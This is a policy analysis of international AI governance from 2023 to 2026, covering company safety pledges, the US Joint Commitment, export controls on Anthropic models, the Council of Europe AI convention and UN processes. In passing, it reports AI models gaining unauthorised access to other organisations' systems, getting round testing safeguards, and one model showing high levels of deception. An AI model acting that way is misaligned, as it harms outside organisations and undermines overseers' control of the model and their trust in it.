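In 2025 the EU offered AI developers a voluntary code of practice that helps signatories meet binding obligations in the EU's AI Act. According to *The Week in AI Governance*, in the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others agreed to sign it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Meta had signed the White House and Seoul pledges, and it signed the Joint Commitment a year later. It may have disliked the code's copyright rules, as xAI did, but xAI's example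 shows that it could have signed only the safety chapter. The most likely explanation is that Meta was willing to make safety promises as long as no regulator could enforce them.

A high score did not mean that a company had its models under control. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* recounts Anthropic's reports of four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and testing incidents that OpenAI and Meta disclosed. All three companies had signed in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores. The incidents did not clearly break the pledges, which did not include a promise to keep models contained. The public knows about the incidents largely because the companies disclosed them.

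OpenAI missed only five of the 30 indicators, including the promise to empower its trust and safety teams. That miss looks more telling now. On the day of the White House signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (summarised in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). This is a single case, and the staff who gave the warnings may not have belonged to a trust and safety team.

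### The wording of the 2026 text

The most important sentence of the Joint Commitment begins "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official compares this wording with that of agreements negotiated by CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. By law, CFIUS's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The former official argues that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could ever show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. CFIUS agreements use "will" or "shall", while the Joint Commitment uses "will" only where the companies say they will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

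The text ends with the statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is close to a promise. But replacing "should" with "shall" throughout would achieve little on its own, because the text has no start date, no test of whether controls are "robust" and no penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies have not agreed on a common auditor or a single testing method either. The external auditors report to a committee of each company's own board, and nothing requires the company to show their findings to the government or the public.

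An enforceable version of the audit clause might require each company, within 90 days, to give an auditor approved by a named agency access to listed systems, to file the auditor's report with that agency, and to pay a fixed sum for each day of delay. Anyone could then tell whether a company had complied. Neither the 2026 text nor the more detailed 2023 pledges met this standard. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be more precise, fit each company's role and allow public verification. The 2026 text does none of these things, and it applies the same four layers to Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as to OpenAI.

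Trump called the agreement "morally binding". According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into the models because they are so complex. If Trump is right, the external audits will be the hardest part of the agreement to carry out.

### The case for pledges

The defenders' best argument is speed, since the six companies signed the accord after one lunch. Sanger, who is otherwise sceptical of the accord, thinks Sacks is undoubtedly right that international agreements would take a long time. The Biden White House needed about 18 months to get China to agree to a single sentence saying that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. When President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the only concrete agreement on AI was a plan for experts from the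 two countries to begin talks.

Voluntary arrangements have also given the US government some access to AI models. It has tested models before release under voluntary agreements since 2024, and more developers joined in May 2026, according to Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*. The agreements that earned OpenAI and Anthropic points in Wang and colleagues' study are part of this programme. Giving a government institute direct access to a model is more substantial than most of the other steps they scored, and it required no legislation.

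Companies also sometimes restrain themselves at their own expense without a legal order. Shortly before the White House meeting, OpenAI stopped work on a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model showed high levels of deception. However, OpenAI made this decision before it signed the accord and under heavy public criticism.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) values the accord's flexibility and its use of outside auditors. Londono also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could punish companies that break their pledges, giving the accord some force without a new law. The obstacle is again the wording, since a regulator would struggle to prove that a company deceived anyone by saying what it believes companies should do. Trump did not mention the commission when he listed the agencies that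 would deal with misuse of AI, which were the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA.

Sanger reports that the accord goes beyond its predecessor because the companies agreed to embed outside experts in their development process, with the power to blow the whistle if something goes wrong. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently proposed this, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors, who visit nuclear sites. Embedding experts would be a considerable advance on the 2023 pledges, because an expert inside a company could see problems that it never publishes. But the published text mentions only a weaker arrangement, assessments by an "independent external auditor or evaluator". Perhaps the companies promised more at the meeting than they put on paper. The nuclear inspectors also work under agreements with governments, whereas an AI company could presumably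 end its arrangement with an expert it found inconvenient.

Several people involved describe the accord as a first step. Amodei called it "a start", and so did Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told Sanger that the Biden administration had known that pledges alone would not be enough and so had followed them with an executive order. Trump revoked that order when he returned to office.

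### A voluntary policy with export controls behind it

On 2 June 2026 US President Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It directed officials to design a "voluntary framework" under which developers could give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency's director decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

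*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected in May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. The draft would have allowed 90 days of access.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards, but argued that the method exposed only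 minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the government's action by writing that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had long held that using software remotely is not an export, and had published three opinions to that effect. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for applying rules about military intelligence in particular countries to all foreigners worldwide.

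Commerce eased the restrictions for approved American organisations on 26 June and lifted them on 30 June. Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the letter, while Mythos remained limited to approved US institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if the company did not keep its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

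Anthropic's promises to Lutnick are therefore better enforced than anything in the four public pledges, even though they are just as vague. They were also costly for the company, which had already lost nearly three weeks of sales of its best models. The episode seems to have influenced OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not quite the process the company thought optimal.

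Two think tanks with quite different politics concluded that the arrangement was not really voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which is friendly to the technology industry, describes the June order as a "de facto involuntary licensing" regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, calls the finished framework voluntary "in name only". The administration completed that framework in early August and has kept it private. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) considers testing models before release reasonable in principle, but objects that the AI framework has no published thresholds. Export rules for encryption and chips do have them, so companies know when those rules apply to them.

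Secret criteria also make it harder to judge voluntary commitments. A company that hands over a model for testing now knows what happened to Anthropic. It may be cooperating out of goodwill, in the hope of avoiding a licence, or both, and full participation in the framework would not show which.

The letter also bears on the choice between pledges and treaties, because it cut off users in countries that had no part in the decision. At the G7 summit that month, with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI at the table, President Macron warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. Washington rejects global governance of AI, but in June it decided on its own which foreigners could use two American models. Countries that rely on company pledges instead of a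 treaty have no agreed limits on that power.

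## The Council of Europe's AI convention and its option on private companies

Summit declarations and company pledges do not legally bind governments. The one AI treaty that would is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024 and opened for signature that September. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. During the negotiations, a group of governments led by the United States tried to keep private companies out of the treaty. They partly succeeded, winning a clause that lets each party choose how to deal with companies, and then signed.

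### The drafts, 2022 to 2024

A committee studied from 2019 to 2021 whether a treaty was feasible. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, then told a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence to write a framework convention of general principles that would be "conducive to innovation". The ministers also opened the talks to the EU and to interested outside states that shared the organisation's values, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). Eleven such states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, joined as observers, but China did not.

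The early drafts covered companies. The committee's chair proposed the first, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which applied to AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". It also banned some uses, such as harmful social scoring that determines access to essential services. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) kept the phrase about public and private actors, but for companies that provide services such as housing or finance, it mainly called for compatibility with existing law.

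| Draft | Private companies | National security | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Covered | Only defence outside the scope | Covered |
| January 2023 | Covered | Only defence outside the scope | Covered |
| July 2023 | Covered | Exceptions where existing law allowed them | Outside the scope, except for risky testing |
| December 2023 | Three rival options | Four rival wordings | Rival wordings |
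| Final text, 2024 | Each party chooses how | Parties may exempt it | Outside the scope until release, except for risky testing |

There is little public record of which countries wanted what, partly because the drafting moved into a closed group in January 2023. *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, cites a press report that the United States had asked for this so that countries' positions would not become public. The committee never formally decided on the change, but according to anonymous sources, the secretariat recorded it in the minutes as a decision because of American pressure and because it wanted the United States to sign.

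Most of the evidence about national positions comes from journalists, law firms and think tanks. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) described an "American-led push to exclude private companies" that might leave the treaty "not worth the paper it is written on". Two later accounts, Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* and the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*, both name the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom as supporting the exclusion. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*, on the final round in March 2024, names all of them except Israel. Britain's written comments from September 2022 are consistent with these accounts, since Britain, unlike several other delegations, did not ask for the treaty to cover the private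 sector. The American role is well established, while Israel's is the least certain.

The main resistance came from the EU, which wanted the treaty to fit its own AI Act. In August 2022 the European Commission told EU governments to stop engaging in the talks, and that November it obtained a mandate to negotiate for the EU. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published in December 2023 contained three options for the treaty's scope. The first applied the treaty to everybody. The second covered public authorities and asked governments only to take "appropriate steps" on companies. The third covered everybody in principle, but let governments address the risks from companies "progressively".

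The plenary of 23 to 26 January 2024 ended in stalemate. Akin reports that the five countries threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies. They wanted an opt-in, under which a party would have no duties concerning companies unless it accepted them. The EU proposed an opt-out, under which a party would have all the duties unless it declined them. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* presents the opt-out as the Commission's attempt to meet American concerns. Even the main opponent of an exemption had therefore accepted by then that some parties would not apply the full treaty to companies.

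During that plenary, SIIA (2024), a software industry trade association, urged Secretary of State Antony Blinken to oppose binding standards for private industry, which it described as "relinquishing the US's regulatory authority to an unelected European body". Members of Congress had argued for the opposite in a letter to the American delegation, posted on the website of the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. They reminded the delegation that the Biden administration itself called the 2023 company pledges "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

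### How observers without a vote got their way

Britain is the only one of the five countries that belongs to the Council of Europe. The other four had no vote, but could attend the meetings, propose wording and take part in drafting. *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the ICC, a business group that attended, lists the United States, Canada and Israel among the countries present. Taking part also gave the four the right to sign as soon as the treaty opened, whereas a non-member that had not taken part would need a unanimous invitation from the parties after the treaty came into force.

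Their influence came from the value of their signatures. According to CADE's account, the treaty would have much less power and reach without the United States, Canada and Japan. The United States was close to being a blocking state, as defined in the first section, because without it most of the companies at issue would have been outside the treaty. In 2026 India was in a similar position to the Council of Europe when it sought an American signature on a summit declaration. But the Council was writing a legal instrument, so changes to its wording would still matter after the signing ceremony.

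### Article 3, clause by clause

Article 3 sets the scope of the convention, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius. Paragraph 1(a) requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Every party must therefore cover a company that runs a benefits system for a ministry.

Paragraph 1(b) requires each party to "address risks and impacts" from all other private activity in a manner that conforms with the convention's object and purpose. When it signs or ratifies, each party must declare whether it will apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Those chapters contain nearly all the convention's substance, including the rules on transparency, accountability, discrimination, remedies and risk management.

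The treaty sets no default, so it differs from both the American opt-in and the European opt-out. A party that never makes a declaration fails to do something the treaty requires. It still has duties regarding companies, but it has not agreed to apply Chapters II to VI to them. *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI* describes the clause as leaving each state to decide whether to include the private sector. That is a fair summary of how Chapters II to VI work, but each state must address the risks from companies whatever it decides.

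A party that declines to apply Chapters II to VI to companies still has to do the following:

- adopt or maintain some legislative, administrative or other measures that address the risks from companies
- keep to its existing international obligations on human rights, which it may not use the option to limit
- report on what it has done within two years of becoming a party, and periodically after that
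- have an independent body that oversees its compliance with whatever obligations it does have

The duty to address risks from private companies' AI activities is easy to satisfy. According to the explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation, it does not necessarily require new legislation, and parties may use "administrative and voluntary measures". This wording suits states that favour voluntary commitments. If the United States ratified the convention, it could choose "other appropriate measures" and list the White House pledges of 2023 and 2026. Other parties could object that those pledges do little about problems such as discrimination in hiring, and so do not address the relevant risks. But they could raise this objection only in negotiations or at the Conference of the Parties, the treaty's follow-up body, which can make recommendations but cannot impose anything.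 If a company broke its pledge, that alone would not put the United States in breach of the convention.

The drafters expected parties that chose the weaker route to change their approach as their regulation of companies developed. A party can amend its declaration at any time, but the treaty does not require the new approach to be stricter.

Paragraph 2 lets parties exempt activities related to protecting their national security interests, "with the understanding that" these are consistent with international law and respect democratic institutions. One December 2023 wording was narrower, covering only "essential" security interests and only "if" the activities were lawful. The negotiators dropped "essential" and replaced "if" with "with the understanding that", which makes it less clear that a state loses the exemption by acting unlawfully. The treaty covers ordinary police work as long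 as national security is not at stake.

Paragraph 3 excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The drafters intended that once a developer releases a system, the treaty would in principle also apply to its design and development. Paragraph 4 excludes national defence entirely.

Other provisions besides the option on companies were dropped or weakened between the drafts and the final text. The December draft still had bracketed provisions on protecting whistleblowers and on the environment, but neither became an article. The bans proposed in 2022 became a duty to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These changes cannot all be attributed to the five countries, as some of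 the bracketed ideas may have lacked support.

### Objections, and the case for the compromise

Civil society groups asked the negotiators to treat public and private actors equally and opposed a blanket exemption for national security. They did so first in a joint statement reproduced in ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) and again in ARTICLE 19's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators*. Another widely endorsed letter, which the Global Governance Institute quotes, warned that exemptions for private actors and national security would together leave "little meaningful protection to individuals".

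The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, had representatives in the EU's delegation but publicly criticised the draft before the last round of negotiations. It objected that the provisions were so general and declaratory that parties would apply them differently, reducing legal certainty. PACE, the Council of Europe's assembly of national parliamentarians, had argued since 2020 that such a treaty should cover private actors. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reported that PACE welcomed the finished draft but regretted that the treaty did not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent".

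The argument for the option is that it was needed to get many states to sign. All five countries did sign, the United States, Britain and Israel on the first day and Canada and Japan in February 2025. The treaty allows no reservations except one for federal states, so without the option, a government that could not accept full duties for companies would have had to stay out. The United States had first sought a treaty limited to public bodies, which would have put no duty on governments to deal with companies. The compromise it signed was better because it does impose that duty.

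Another point in the option's favour is that it matters less in Europe than the criticism implies. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that the treaty's scope has to be understood in the context of the body that negotiated it. Members of the Council of Europe are bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which already obliges them in some cases to protect people from abuse by private parties, and the EU has its AI Act. The option gives the most freedom to countries with neither, the most important of which is the United States.

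This makes the bargain look worse, because the companies that civil society most wanted to reach are largely American, and the treaty would demand little of the United States concerning them in exchange for its signature. In Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, Nick Reiners of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, called the treaty not especially legally binding for this kind of reason. He thought the EU had signed in an attempt to "internationalise the AI Act". If so, the EU and the United States could both sign while changing very little at home.

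The option was written to satisfy one group of states, but any other state that joins the treaty can use it too. Ukraine, which was not among the five, is the only state so far to have chosen "other appropriate measures". When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister particularly welcomed the flexibility that the treaty leaves to states, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. Both countries may have signed even without the option, in which case it weakened the treaty there without gaining anything.

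### Signatures and ratifications by late 2026

The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe, and has one. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced, but the EU is not a member state. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed the following position in late October 2026:

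| | Number | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, Council of Europe members | 15 | Includes Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine |
| Signed, non-member states | 5 | Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States, Uruguay |
| Signed and ratified | 1 | The EU |
| Declared that Chapters II to VI will apply to companies | 2 | Norway, and the EU through its AI Act |
| Declared "other appropriate measures" | 1 | Ukraine |

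No EU country has signed separately. Six of the eleven states outside the Council of Europe that helped write the treaty, including Australia and Mexico, have not signed either. If the four ratifications still needed all arrived in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027, after a waiting period of a little over three months.

These figures weaken the case for the compromise less than they seem to. None of the five countries has ratified or made a declaration, but neither has Iceland or Switzerland, and Norway, which accepted full coverage of companies on the first day, has not ratified. Slow ratification is therefore poor evidence that the five never meant to join. Still, the United States is very unlikely to ratify under an administration that rejects global governance of AI. The negotiators made a permanent concession to obtain American participation, and a change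 of president may have made it pointless within five months of the signature.

### How much the convention covers frontier AI safety

The Council of Europe's AI convention contains very little on AI safety. Its drafters took some inspiration from the Bletchley Declaration, but the treaty concerns AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe describes it as technology-neutral, and it has no category for the most capable models and no threshold for dangerous capabilities. The word "safety" does not appear in it. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had an article on "safety, security and robustness", under which parties had to ensure that adequate requirements were in place. Under the final version of the article, headed "Reliability", parties are to take measures "as appropriate"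 to promote reliability and trust, which "could include" requirements on quality and security.

A government could still use the treaty against some frontier risks. An AI system that helped to kill people would clearly affect human rights, so the duty to identify and mitigate risks arguably covers that danger. Article 16 calls for testing before first use "where appropriate", which the explanatory report says may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system. But these duties apply to companies only in parties that chose full coverage, and each party decides how far they go.

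The research exclusion is the more serious gap, because some of the worst frontier risks arise before release, while a developer is training a model or using it internally. The exception for risky testing might cover incidents like those mentioned earlier, in which models under test got into other organisations' systems, but it is hard to say whether it would apply before anything had gone wrong. Article 25 clearly does extend to research. It requires parties to exchange relevant information, as appropriate, on risks that have arisen "in research contexts and in relation to the private sector". That could be useful if the countries with the leading developers were parties, but at present none of them is, except through the EU, and China cannot sign without an invitation.

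The treaty's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so its parties could in principle add one on frontier AI. Amending the convention itself would be harder, because an amendment takes effect only after every party accepts it. Parties that want frontier rules would probably do better to negotiate a separate protocol, which the others could decline to join.

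## The United Nations and frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

China and most developing countries had no part in writing the Council of Europe's convention. All 193 member states can take part at the United Nations, where since 2024 they have created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can make rules, and General Assembly resolutions generally do not bind states. Governments at the UN have therefore argued less about treaties than about whether the UN should deal with AI governance at all, and whether its discussions may end in a negotiated text.

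### The Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325

In September 2024 the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts, recommended a panel like those that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and a recurring dialogue to work towards a multilateral framework for governing AI. Later that month governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the broader Pact for the Future, and decided in the Compact to set up both. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, gives this history.

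Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on how the two bodies would work, which began in January 2025 and had produced a first draft and four revisions by mid-July. The third revision asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint diplomats to steer consultations on an AI governance resolution. The fourth dropped this request. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) identified this as the main substantive change. The AI governance resolution would not have been binding, so whoever wanted the change was probably resisting any negotiated text, not only a treaty.

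The exclusion of military AI also became stricter. The opening paragraph of the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) mentions the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. In the next draft, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. In the July text, the activities of the panel and the Dialogue "are limited to the non-military domain".

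On 17 July the two chairs put the fourth revision under a silence procedure until 1 p.m. the next day, according to a letter to delegations from the Costa Rican chair and a Spanish colleague (Chan Valverde, 2025). Under this procedure a text stands unless somebody objects before the deadline, much like a consensus rule with a time limit. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities*, 2025). The gap of more than five weeks may mean that a delegation broke the silence, or only that the Assembly took time to schedule the item.

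Resolution 79/325 gives the panel 40 members, whose main task is to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in one annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). The panel presents this report to the Dialogue, where governments and other participants discuss it. The Dialogue's co-chairs then write a summary, which governments do not negotiate.

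The published drafts do not show which governments asked for these limits. The United States is the obvious candidate because it soon rejected UN governance of AI outright, and its conduct on the day of adoption is consistent with this. United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the official account of that meeting, records that a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, passed by 114 votes to 1, with only the United States against. A government willing to vote alone could easily have forced a vote on AI too, so by August the AI resolution probably contained nothing that the United States badly wanted to stop.

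Developing countries are less likely to have asked for the ban on negotiated outcomes. After the adoption, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but nobody should mistake this for giving up its priorities. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke (2026), a former negotiator for this bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a negotiated outcome as one way to deepen the UN's role in future.

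The rule that the panel cannot prescribe policy may have had wider support. According to CSIS, many governments stressed their sovereignty and their right to shape the panel, while many Western ones wanted an independent body chosen on merit. Both groups could accept this limit. The wording of the limit also resembles the way the UN's climate science panel describes its own reports, so the drafters may have borrowed an established formula.

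### The American rejection of September 2025

The United States had let the resolution through, but four weeks later, on 24 September 2025, White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. No American official attended the launch of the Dialogue the next day, although Microsoft and Meta took part. CSIS describes the United States as the only country to push back.

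The Trump administration had set out its reasons that July in its AI Action Plan. It argued that many international efforts favoured "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and were increasingly open to Chinese influence. It preferred to spread American standards by exporting American technology. Kratsios also called existential risk from AI an "ideological fixation", whereas defenders of voluntary agreements mostly accept that the risk is real.

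CSIS read the speech as sceptical of voluntary compacts as well as UN rules. The United States has been more selective since then. It signed the New Delhi declaration and, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a joint statement with 34 other countries at a June 2026 meeting of its Pax Silica initiative. That statement supports a pro-growth approach to AI. Washington therefore seems to judge an international text more by its content and by who runs the forum than by its legal force.

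China took the opposite position in the same Security Council debate. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu condemned "high fences around a small yard", an apparent reference to American export controls, and called for norms and standards developed through international consensus. CSIS thinks this approach would dilute American influence. It would also carry little risk for China, since a consensus rule would let it block anything it disliked.

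### The Geneva session of July 2026

The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). The United States attended only at working level. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Roberto Viola of the European Commission, speaking for the EU, stressed the need for independent science and warned against a race to the bottom.

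The scientific panel, co-chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report there. The report estimates that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while methods for reliably controlling the agents lag behind. It also warns that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. The co-chairs nevertheless declined to recommend policies, arguing that this would politicise the panel's evidence. The resolution would also have made recommendations awkward.

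Before the session, organisers spent six months on consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning helping countries acquire computing power, data and skills. Most other groups ranked safety first. Most UN members have no frontier developer and seem to worry more about being left without the technology than about losing control of it. A strict safety treaty might therefore struggle to win a majority at the UN even if no great power opposed it.

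The Co-Chairs' Summary reflects these priorities, and its recurring themes include AI divides, infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. It records areas where views were converging, but no government has to accept it. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

People who attended a Brookings discussion of the summer's meetings disagreed about the Geneva meeting. Several thought the panel's report had taken the UN beyond capacity-building into safety and security, and saw the meeting as the first real chance for developing countries to influence global AI governance. Others found the talks in Geneva abstract and the next steps unclear. The favourable view of the report is fair, but a report with no recommendations can only influence governments that want to act on it.

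### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Two months later, a group of leaders asked for something more demanding. On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a one-page appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces with the names of its first supporters. They cited recent cases of AI systems that had got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They called for:

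- companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks
- governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give all regions access to expertise
- UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds

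Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the appeal.

The launch press release from the President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), listed 22 leaders from 20 countries, including Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) reported 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The difference may be because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, or another country may have joined overnight.

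According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, France was not among the signatories at launch and had still not signed two days later. Neither had the United States, China, Britain, Japan, India or South Korea. The article cautions that a missing signature does not necessarily mean opposition to the principle.

Some reports made the Call sound stronger than it is. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), a news agency story in The Jakarta Post, said the leaders urged "binding safety measures", but neither "binding" nor "treaty" appears in the Call. "Mandatory" describes the testing that companies should include in their own protocols, and no government promises to pass a law requiring it. The states are only to "explore" an institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that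 the Call leaves governments to negotiate the thresholds, the testing regime and the agency itself. The Call is voluntary, though its signatories appear to want something firmer.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, as cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported. David Sacks made the same point about delay to defend company pledges, but Spielkamp wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. That would probably be faster than a treaty, but it depends on the United States being willing to prosecute its leading AI companies.

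The signatories' larger difficulty is that very little of the activity they want to control happens in their countries. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Even if every other country signed, the Call would therefore cover only about a tenth of that computing power. The signatories could still require testing before a company sells a model in their markets, as the EU can under its AI Act. But they could not easily regulate a model that an American developer trains and uses internally, and the incidents that prompted the Call happened during testing.

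Signing did not mean breaking with Washington. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU had all joined Pax Silica in June.

### Trump, Xi and a hotline

President Trump told the General Assembly that week that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" on AI. The Irish Times remarked that the institution in the Call sounded something like what Trump had in mind. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, Kratsios said that international dialogue on AI, there or in any other forum, "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On this view even a discussion is a risk, because governments may later use it as the basis for negotiations. One draft of resolution 79/325 had planned that step, which suggests that the worry has some foundation.

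China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same meeting that governments should form "a consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He also criticised "exclusive small circles" in technology, a reference to Pax Silica. China also looks to the UN, but it had not signed the Call. It may have disliked the provisions on outside evaluators and verification, which were not among the tasks Fu listed (aligning strategies, governance and technical standards), or it may not have wanted to join an initiative that European governments had written. China has been building an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to establish in July 2026. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that no Western country had joined and called the organization more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments.

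President Xi visited Washington the same week. According to The Irish Times, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline to alert each other to high-risk AI incidents. Sanger's account mentions only a plan for experts to begin talks, so the governments may have agreed to the hotline in principle and left the details for the experts to settle. Trump told reporters that the leaders had not spent much time on AI, saying, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot."

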